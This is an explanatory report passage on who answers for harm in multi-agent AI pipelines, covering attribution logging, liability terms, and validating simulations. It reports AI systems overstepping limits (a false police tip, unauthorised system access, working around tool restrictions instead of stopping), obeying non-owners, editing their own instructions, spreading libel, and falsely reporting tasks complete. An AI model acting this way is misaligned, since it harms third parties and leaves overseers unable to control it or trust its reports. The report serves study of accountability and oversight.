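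Attribution completeness is the fraction of relevant actions whose whole chain an auditor can recover from the log. Relevant actions are those a policy might govern, such as using a tool, changing a file, approving something or delegating a task. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the auditor can recover, counting back from the party that acted.

Suppose the shop's agents take 10 relevant actions in a day, each with a chain of four parties, and the log includes all 10. For six actions, the log leads back to the employee. For the other four, it stops at the coder, the second party in the chain. Attribution completeness is 6/10, or 0.6. Chain depth is (6 × 4 + 4 × 2)/10, or 3.2.

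Now suppose the agents also took two actions that were not logged. Both measures include every relevant action, logged or not, so completeness falls to 0.5 (6/12) and depth to about 2.7 (32/12). A company that counted only logged actions would overstate both.

Depth can be misleading without completeness. If the log traced all 10 original actions back to the planner but never to the employee, depth would be 3.0, only slightly lower than before, but completeness would be zero because no action could be connected to a person.

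An auditor can calculate these measures only by knowing the true chains and which actions are missing from the log, so they suit trial runs better than investigations. *Auditable Agents* does not report either measure for a working system, but it describes a program that checks and records each tool call before it happens. The program reliably identifies the agent that made the call but captures only part of the chain above it. If the logs are lost, the text itself may still show which agent wrote it. One method, which must be installed before anything goes wrong, hides a statistical signal in whatever each agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, it matched between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent.

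Even a complete chain shows only who delegated to whom. The shop's chain would lead from the deletion back to the employee, whose request was clear.

### The step at fault and the party that answers

Most benchmarks assume that the agent that acted at the faulty step is responsible. *ReCast* (2026), a study with 1,496 labelled failures, states this as a rule. LongRCA Bench labels the role and the step separately, so the role at fault need not be the one that took the step, but it must still appear in the log. A manager who decided that reviewers would see only test results could therefore not be labelled as at fault if the manager does not appear in the log.

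The annotators also have to name someone for every failure, so they cannot answer that nobody was responsible. Zhang, Feng and colleagues removed cases where they could not resolve the ambiguity. Such labels can test a prediction that errors will start with the planner, but not a prediction of a responsibility gap, which also depends on what each party knew, what its duties were and whether it took reasonable care.

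In the shop, a good method would find that the run went wrong at the planner's message. The developers would then know what to repair, but a planning agent can hardly answer to the customers who lost their accounts. The reviewer could be asked to answer to them, but never saw the employee's request. Whoever designed a review that left out this request may have the most to explain, but took no part in the run.

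## Incidents, contracts and working practice

Researchers build benchmarks from runs they already know failed. When agents are in everyday use, somebody first has to notice that something went wrong, which can take months.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police site that collects tips from the public. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages was on the tip site, and the model filled in the form as if it might know something about the case. The tip ended up in the site's spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

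The police found out on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a news report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the tip.

Fortune's account mentions no second agent, so the delegation chain seems to have had a single link, from Anthropic's staff to the model. It is hard to find a responsibility gap here, because Anthropic both built the model and set it the task, which puts the company in much the same position as the lone engineer in Königs's example. Although nobody at Anthropic asked for a false tip, anyone who lets a model make up tasks and perform them on random websites can expect it to submit some forms that it shouldn't, which makes them responsible by Thompson's standard.

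Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases into four categories. Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server with a basic flaw, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its tool for fetching webpages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

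All four categories concern Claude's own actions, not delegation between agents, but they still matter for pipelines. Anthropic found that in most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. If a planning agent delegates a task with a restriction, the next agent might not respect the restriction.

### Agents that influence one another

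In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could affect one another. Six agents ran for two weeks on separate virtual machines, with their own email accounts and memory that lasted between conversations. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They talked to people, and in some cases to other agents, on Discord. Twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which things went wrong.

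In one case, an agent shared libellous material with other agents. In another, unsafe practices spread from agent to agent. Both cases involve influence more than delegation, because the agents passed on a claim or a habit rather than a task, but they raise the same question about who is responsible.

The obvious one to blame for the libel is whoever started it. Humans initiated most of the agents' actions in the study, so this will often be a person, and the experiments on chains of human behaviour suggest that people would blame them. But the agents were vulnerable to people who pretended to be their owners, so the name on a message may not show who wrote it.

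The first agent's owner, the person who set it up and controls its permissions, could have limited what it was able to send. But the agents sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners. They could also edit the files containing their operating instructions, so by the day of the harm an agent might have been following instructions its owner had never seen. The owners of the receiving agents could have restricted whose messages their agents acted on, which would have stopped the material from spreading further but not from being written. The companies that trained the models shaped how readily the agents repeat what they read, but knew nothing about this claim.

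Each of these parties had some power to limit the damage, and perhaps none of them knew it was happening. Whether that is a gap depends on how closely an owner should watch an agent that runs day and night. Shapira and colleagues published the full log of the Discord conversations, so an outsider can at least read what the agents sent each other there. Someone libelled by agents in ordinary use would probably have no such record.

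Several agents also reported that they had completed a task when they had not. One was supposed to delete confidential information but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client instead, without properly checking that the information was gone. A delegating agent would miss this kind of failure if it relied on the report, but might catch it by checking the files.

The study's main limitation is that the researchers were looking for failures, so, as Shapira and colleagues point out, their eleven examples can demonstrate vulnerabilities but cannot show how common they are. The agents also showed little independence. Both of their ways of acting on a schedule often malfunctioned, and even after repairs the agents rarely used them without explicit instructions. In one of the failed attacks, the agents coordinated with one another over suspicious requests, which suggests that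 other agents were not always a danger.

### Failures that nobody notices

Anthropic found its October cases because it searched for them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company's report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) does give numbers, for more serious incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Like the shop's coder, Claude was working from a wrong description supplied by somebody else.

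Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed some transcripts that contained a fourth. These turned up in August, while the company was preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including the logs of subagents (agents started by other agents), and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

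The first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, and the second found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. Neither figure measures how often Claude breaks into systems when it has the chance. The first search covered only tests that Anthropic thought might have had internet access, and it missed one incident. In the second, about 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so most of them could not have contained such an incident. A modeller setting the chance of harm per run would get a value about 2,500 times higher from the first search than from the second.

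Few companies search their records like this, and nobody publishes a count of the delegations that went well, so comparing reported incidents can be misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents working alone cause harm in 1 run in 1,000, and people notice and report half of those cases. Pipelines cause harm in 3 runs in 1,000, but people notice and report only a tenth of those cases because the error happened several hand-offs earlier. Single agents would then produce 0.5 reports per 1,000 runs and pipelines 0.3, so pipelines would look safer even though they cause harm three times as often.

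### Who the contracts hold responsible

By the time somebody notices a failure, contracts may already have settled who is liable. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 terms of service and related documents for nine AI coding tools. Two researchers independently read the documents and recorded how each one dealt with matters such as ownership and liability. The documents typically give users rights to the tool's output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful.

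Anthropic's consumer terms limit the company's total liability to the amount the user has paid or $100, whichever is greater. Cursor, Replit and JetBrains require users to cover these companies' losses from certain claims. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims about its models' output, but not if the customer has switched off or ignored relevant safety features.

Treude concludes that the documents treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent. Users are responsible "regardless of how much autonomous action the agent took", so it makes no difference whether they typed each line of code with the tool's help or went home and left it running. Anthropic's terms do anticipate agents that operate software, but the risk still falls on the user. (The sample is not exhaustive, and one of the documents, for Amazon's CodeWhisperer, dates from April 2023, before coding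 agents were in wide use.)

In the shop example, the user is the shop. If the coding agent picks the wrong date, the shop bears nearly all the loss. Under a cap like Anthropic's, a shop that had paid $240 for the agent could recover at most $240. The terms do not settle whether the employee, the reviewer or the manager should have prevented the mistake. They also do not bind the customers, who never agreed to them and can still complain to the shop.

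Signing the terms also gives nobody new power to prevent harm, so under Jiang and Naumov's rule the same parties would be responsible for the lost accounts whatever the contract said. Liability does give the shop a reason to gain that power, for instance by keeping backups, but only if the shop knows what it has agreed to. Treude notes that tools rarely show developers these obligations while they work.

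### When the hand-offs leave no record

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Anita Srinivasan, a master's student in law, argued in a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that the law is not enough when agents from several companies work together. If the shop's planner, coder and testing agent each came from a different developer, AB 316 would stop all three developers from using that defense, but it would not determine which of them had to pay.

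Anita Srinivasan argues that existing legal rules also struggle with this. Product-liability rules about component parts assume that somebody chose the parts in advance, whereas a planning agent may choose another company's agent during a job. The rule that holds a principal responsible for an agent's actions requires that the principal authorised them, but perhaps no human chose that combination of agents. A court could instead treat the developers as joint wrongdoers. But without a record of what passed between the agents at each hand-off, the person suing would find it almost impossible to show which agent caused the harm, and the court would have no basis for dividing the fault.

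The post cites no case that anyone lost because of missing records, and how much they matter depends on who is suing. The shop's customers could sue it without knowing anything about its agents. Missing records would do more harm to the shop if it then tried to recover the money from the developers.

Anita Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry at every hand-off, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. That would raise attribution completeness, provided the log could also be traced to the person who set the task. Another proposal is to give agents a standard form of identity so that investigators can connect each one to its developer. Legislators would also decide how to divide liability between developers. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise.

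Under that presumption, a court could name a responsible party even without any records. For the lost accounts, that would be the planner's developer, which seems about right. But like Sun's accountability weights, the presumption does not depend on which agent made the mistake, and a developer whose planner had done nothing wrong would struggle to prove it without records.

### Stopping to ask

A rule can also take effect before any harm occurs. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, from Google DeepMind, describes a liability firebreak as a point where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for authority. The paper recommends stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than for reversible ones, such as flagging an entry. The shop could have applied this distinction by having its agents mark old accounts for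 deletion and wait a month before deleting them. A customer or an employee might have spotted the mistake in that time.

The paper's proposal responds to a concern that current models carry out almost any request that does not break a safety rule. In a long chain, a small misreading can then pass from agent to agent, with each acting as "an unthinking router". Under the proposal, agents would question a request that is technically safe but ambiguous in context.

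At a firebreak, an agent either accepts liability or stops and asks a person. If it accepts liability, the shop knows whom to bill but the accounts are no safer, whereas asking gives a person a chance to save them. An agent has no money, so accepting liability also means little unless a company agrees to cover the losses, and the terms of service that Treude studied suggest that few developers would volunteer to do so. Most firebreaks would therefore probably end in a question to a person.

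That person needs time to answer. If the shop's agents make 240 changes a day and ask only about the one in eight that deletes something, the reviewer gets 30 questions a day, about as many changes as the reviewer in the earlier example could understand in that time. If the agents ask about every change, the reviewer is overloaded. Each question also has to include the employee's original request, because a reviewer who is asked only whether to delete accounts more than two years old may well say yes.

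The agent must also stop when it is supposed to. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back to their owners, and Anthropic's models often worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Building the firebreak into the shop's database would therefore be safer than relying on an agent to apply it, because no deletion could go ahead without approval.

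### Explaining somebody else's decision

Some workers already have to answer for a machine's decisions. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) spent about an hour and a half interviewing each of 16 people in the United States who used AI systems at work. The table shows how the systems' role differed between the three fields.

| Field | Workers | What the AI system did | What the worker had to do |
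|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 6 | Suggested diagnoses or flagged abnormalities | Make the final decision and answer for it |
| Finance | 5 | Approved or refused loans | Explain the decision to the customer |
| Management | 5 | Assigned shifts and resources, or recommended a course of action | Follow it, or justify not doing so |

Only the five finance workers regularly had to explain the system's decisions. One said that customers are "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me". Another said they could only apologise when one of two friends in very similar situations got a loan and the other did not. This is close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a moral accountability gap.

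Two branch managers among the finance workers mentioned customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster. They thought the system had not taken this into account, but it gave them few ways to record an exception or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide has moved to the AI. A law that made these workers responsible for every refusal would give customers somebody to blame without improving their chances of a loan. The workers would be in something like a moral crumple zone, although the interviews were about difficult conversations, not accidents.

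The authority to overrule a system may not be enough either. A recruiting director said that the team usually followed the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why. If people have to justify only their disagreements, they will presumably disagree less often than they should. A modeller who gives a simulated reviewer the power to block a change should therefore consider how hard it is for the reviewer to use that power.

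The study is small, and each AI role occurred mainly in one field, so Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the workers' problems came from the role or from the nature of banking, medicine or management. They did not interview customers or the executives who chose the systems. None of the workers described one AI agent delegating to another. Their difficulties arose with a single system between the institution and the person who had to explain its decisions, while the shop's reviewer had three agents between the employee's request and the approval.

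## Checking the simulations against the evidence

A simulation of the shop could produce sensible numbers and still be wrong about which hand-offs will cause trouble. Validation means checking a model's output against observations that the modeller did not use to build it. Before that, the modeller has to check the program and its assumptions, because a match with the evidence means little if it comes from a bug or a setting that happens to fit.

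### Code and assumptions

Bugs are a serious risk. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) notes that attempts to replicate older agent-based models almost always failed, and that some published findings were caused by software bugs. One safeguard is to run a case with a known answer. If the shop's testing agent and reviewer each independently catch 80% of dangerous changes, the program should let through about 4%. If it lets through 20%, one of the two checks probably isn't running.

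Another safeguard is to have someone else rebuild the model from its description. In 2006, ecologists introduced a standard format for such descriptions, the ODD protocol ("Overview, Design concepts, Details"). It has seven elements: the model's purpose and the patterns for judging it, the entities and their variables, the order of events, the design concepts, the starting conditions, the input data and the detailed submodels. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) updated it in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." They had found that many modellers described the model they had in mind and left out details that a reader would need to rebuild the program.

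Alqithami's first paper would not meet this standard, because it names a measure of responsibility but gives no formula for it. Under the protocol, modellers should also state which behaviour they impose and which arises from the agents' own decisions. In Paes's model of scapegoating, for example, the modeller imposes the relief that follows an expulsion.

Once the code is right, the modeller can vary the assumptions. Simulations built on language models can be very sensitive to seemingly trivial details, as Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. The researchers described each agent as a strategic player who wanted to maximise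 its payoff. They wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Changing the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but the same change moved another model's rate by only one point.

A modeller who simulates the shop's reviewer with a language model should therefore try several wordings and layouts of the reviewer's job description, and repeat this for each model. Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need more of this testing, with exploratory simulations needing the least, those that claim to explain a mechanism needing more, and those that inform policy needing the most. A forecast that a particular pipeline will produce a responsibility gap belongs in the last group, because managers might reorganise their oversight in response.

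Such testing costs money. Larooij and Törnberg consider a simulation of 100 agents that each interact ten times per step for 100 steps. At June 2025 prices, one run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000. With the more capable GPT-4.1, a run cost $100, so the same test would cost $100,000. (They put it at half a million, which seems to be a slip.)

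Rare harms make the problem worse. If a pipeline lets through a dangerous change in 4% of runs, a modeller who does 30 runs has a 29% chance of never seeing it happen.

### Reproducing known patterns

Modellers following the ODD protocol are expected to state at the start which observed patterns they will use to judge the model. Grimm and colleagues warn that a purpose such as "to explore" a system is too vague for anyone to tell whether the model succeeded. Terms also need definitions, since a model that predicts "vulnerability to flooding" could be about drownings, travel delays or property damage. "Diffusion of responsibility" is just as ambiguous, because it can be formal or behavioural.

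Pattern-oriented modelling uses several observed patterns at once to build and test a model. The modeller includes only the parts of the system needed to produce the patterns, tries rival rules for how agents behave, and keeps the rules that reproduce the patterns. *Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support* describes each pattern as a filter for rejecting bad parameter values and inaccurate representations of processes. A model that reproduces many patterns at once is more credible than one that fits a single curve.

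The team experiments can help rule out some models of pipelines. For example, adding reviewers did not reliably make a team as safe as a single agent. A simulation in which every reviewer independently catches 80% of dangerous changes would have trouble reproducing this result, because each new reviewer would catch most of the dangerous changes that earlier reviewers missed.

Passing the filters doesn't prove the model has the right mechanism. As Conte and Paolucci (2014) explain in *On agent-based modeling and computational social science*, an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is necessary. Suppose the shop's testing agent runs very few tests. It may be relying on the reviewer to catch mistakes, or it may be running exactly the tests the coder asked for. A simulation based on either explanation would reproduce the small number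 of tests.

To tell the two explanations apart, the modeller needs a situation where they predict different behaviour. If the shop removes the reviewer and tells the testing agent so, an agent that relied on the reviewer should test more, while one that only follows instructions should carry on as before. *Investigating biocomplexity through the agent-based paradigm* calls this approach strong inference and recommends including null theories among the rivals.

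Larooij and Törnberg also warn that a language model may reproduce a famous finding from memory, as may have happened in the repeat of the seizure experiment. Patterns published after the model's training ended are therefore safer filters.

### How often researchers validate

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers had validated simulations of human social behaviour built on language models. They found 209 papers in a database search in March 2025 and added others from the reference lists. After they excluded papers that did not fit, such as those whose agents never interacted, 35 remained.

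Fifteen of the 35 relied only on subjective checks, and 22 used such checks as their main method. Some researchers asked people whether the agents' behaviour was believable, and some asked a language model, which is circular. Others argued that the results resembled a well-known social pattern without making a numerical comparison. About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, such as posts by real users or the results of experiments on people. Most of the 35 reported a single run. (One person classified all the studies, so a second reader might have counted some of them differently.)

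The review sets three requirements for validation. The evidence must concern the mechanism or outcome being modeled, it must come from data on people or from preregistered experiments, and the results must hold up over several runs. Many studies fail the first requirement. For example, checking that agents' posts sound human does little to validate a simulation of how an algorithm affects sharing on social media. The review also classes tests of internal consistency as verification, which shows whether a model works as designed, not whether it represents the world.

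These findings apply more to the human parts of a pipeline than to its AI agents. A language model playing the shop's human reviewer might read all 240 of a day's changes with the same attention, which no person would. But the shop's coding agent is a language model, so a researcher can run the same model with the same instructions and observe what it does, without wondering whether the simulated agent is realistic. The results may go out of date when the shop switches to a new model. The review does not cover these experiments because it excluded studies mainly about completing tasks.

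### Predictions and observations

The table compares several models with the most relevant evidence. The prediction in the last row is what a hypothetical modeller would expect after fitting a simulation to the hospital task alone.

| Model | Prediction | Relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold theorem | One-way pipelines can always be governed | A largely one-way team caught far fewer sepsis cases than a single agent | Not a refutation, because the theorem does not predict behaviour |
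| Naumov and Tao's theorem | Only a single decision-maker avoids formal diffusion | Appointing a safety lead raised the sepsis score by 26 points | Similar advice, but the theorem does not predict the result |
| Responsibility vacuum | Above a certain workload, reviewers stop understanding changes | Patent examiners with less time per application did worse work | Overload is plausible, but nobody has tested for a sudden collapse |
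| Alqithami's responsibility scores | The agent with the highest score caused the harm | It was a planted saboteur 97% of the time | Supported in simulation, for saboteurs only |
| Preferential attachment | Organisations that others have accused attract more accusations | It did not reproduce the Grenfell network | Failed |
| Shapley value, as a description of people | Total blame stays the same however a story divides up the AI | The total rose from 123 to 177 points when a story described two parts | Probably wrong, though the figures come from separate studies |
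| Bartling and Fischbacher's formula | People punish players for making an unfair outcome more likely | It explained 42% of the variation but underestimated the punishment of delegators | Partly supported |
| Ranking by duty and capacity | Parties with both receive the most fault | It got the order right in 84% of pairs, against 58% by chance | Supported for the order, not the amounts |
| Team gap fitted to the sepsis task | A team of Mythos Preview agents will score 59 points lower than one agent | The gap on the news task was 3 points | Failed on the new task |

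None of these is a forecast that a particular pipeline would produce a responsibility gap.

The first row is weaker evidence against the theorem than it seems. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) prove in *The Accountability Horizon* that responsibility becomes impossible to divide only where people and highly autonomous AI agents influence one another in a loop. The coders in the sepsis experiment could affect one another through the files in their shared folder, but no person took part once the work had begun. The theorem therefore does not rule out dividing responsibility for the missed patients.

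The team still did badly, because assigning responsibility doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. To refute the claim about one-way pipelines, someone would have to find such a pipeline where no division of responsibility meets the theorem's four conditions. The example of the three workers on a scaffold comes much closer to doing that than the experiment does.

A governable arrangement is not necessarily safe, though. Tibebu and Shemtaga give the example of 20 elected officials and staff who use four AI systems to draft policies, summarise public comments, analyse regulations and answer letters. The officials review everything before acting, and the systems get no feedback from them while a decision is under way. The paper counts this arrangement as governable however autonomous the systems become. Its model does not cover whether the officials have time to read what they approve.

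In the second row, the theorem and the experiment both favour putting one party in charge, but this agreement is more a coincidence than a successful prediction. Srinivasan and colleagues deny that the theorem predicts their result, and the details of the experiment support them. Every coder in the standard team already had tools for editing files in the shared folder. Appointing a safety lead gave one of them a duty and explicit permission to change anything, but took no tools away from the others. Under a theory based only on what each party can do, the two teams would differ little, so the theory would not predict the 26-point rise in the score.

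Preferential attachment, a simple model of scapegoating, failed in a more informative way. Devoto and Cipriotti tested it on several features of the Grenfell network at once, much as pattern-oriented modelling recommends. It produced too little clustering and mutual accusation, and split the organisations into separate communities that did not exist at the inquiry. They conclude that scapegoating alone cannot explain the network, but the failure counts only against this version of scapegoating. A model in which organisations pick on weak targets might do better. Devoto and Cipriotti suggest trying models with explicit decision rules and testing them on other disasters, such as Hurricane Katrina and Fukushima. Testing on a second inquiry would show whether a rule fitted to Grenfell can predict new data.

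The last row shows why new cases matter. Across the five Claude models that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, those with larger gaps on the hospital task tended, if anything, to have smaller gaps on news. The correlation is about −0.7, though with only five models this could easily be chance. The two safety scores also measure different things, so there is no reason to expect equal numbers. But a modeller who fitted a single "neglect rate" to the hospital results would have mispredicted both the size of the news gap and which model had the largest.

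Broader patterns generalised better. Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals were again less ethical than a single agent's. Adding an ethics lead with authority over the team raised the ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. The same combination had worked best on both programming tasks. A simulation might therefore predict which remedy will help in a new pipeline even if it cannot predict how much harm will occur. That would fit the view in *Integrating models of human behaviour between the individual and population levels* that agent-based models are often better at exploring mechanisms than at predicting real behaviour, and that their results are hard to generalise.

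### A fair forecasting test

None of the studies has tested whether a simulation can predict responsibility gaps. A fair test would first need to define a gap. For example, a hand-off could count as one if harm started there and no single person or organisation met three conditions: a duty to prevent the harm, the information to recognise it and the power to stop it. The definition must also specify which people and organisations to consider. In the shop, the reviewer lacked the information, but there would be no gap if a manager who designed the review met all three conditions.

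The simulation should forecast the chance that harm starting at a given hand-off will leave a gap, and the researchers should score only the hand-offs where harm does start. Otherwise a simulation could score well by predicting which hand-offs are safe, which is useful but a different skill.

The test must use pipelines that the modeller has not already studied, because the same agents behaved so differently on two tasks. It should include different jobs, models and ways of organising the team.

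The modeller would give the forecasts to somebody else to hold before the first run, and the people who run the pipelines should not see them. A sensible manager who learned that a hand-off had an 80% chance of leaving a gap would name an owner for it, and the forecast would then look wrong because the manager had acted on it. Withholding such a warning from a real hospital would be indefensible, so the test should use made-up patients and customers. Researchers might also have to plant some errors to get enough cases, despite the drawbacks.

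Afterwards, judges who have seen neither the forecasts nor the simulation would decide whether each harm left a gap. They would need records of what every party read and wrote, and must be free to answer that nobody was responsible. At least two should judge each case, because even trained annotators often disagree about where a run went wrong. If the judges cannot agree on what counts as a gap, no forecast can be very accurate.

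The simulation also needs a simple baseline for comparison, such as the rule that gaps occur where no owner is named. Anyone can apply this rule by reading the pipeline's job descriptions, so there is little reason to build an elaborate simulation unless it predicts gaps more accurately.

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a gap counts as 1 and no gap as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose a simulation makes forecasts for four hand-offs. Harm later starts at each of them in separate runs, and the judges find gaps at the first and third.

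| Hand-off | Forecast | Gap found? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Second | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.90, so the Brier score is 0.225, slightly better than 0.25. The simple rule might do far better or worse than the simulation. Suppose it forecasts 0.8 where no owner is named and 0.2 elsewhere. It then scores 0.04 if the first and third hand-offs lack owners, but 0.34 if the first and second do.

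Always forecasting 0.5 is also a weak baseline when gaps are rare. If only 5% of harms leave a gap, a forecaster who always says 0.05 will score about 0.05 without knowing anything about individual pipelines. The test should therefore include a baseline that always predicts the rate of gaps in earlier cases.

Four cases are too few to settle whether the simulation forecasts well. If the gaps had fallen at random, with an even chance at each hand-off, its forecasts would still have scored better than 0.25 in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes, or 31% of the time. A single disputed label could also reverse the result. If the judges had decided that there was no gap at the first hand-off, the simulation would have scored 0.375.

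An average lead of 0.025 is small compared with how much the errors vary from case to case. If they kept varying as much as in the table, the test would need roughly 360 independent hand-offs to put a lead of that size two standard errors from zero. A better simulation would need fewer. The cases would have to come from many different pipelines, because hand-offs in the same pipeline are not independent: a manager who forgot to name an owner for one may well have forgotten the others.
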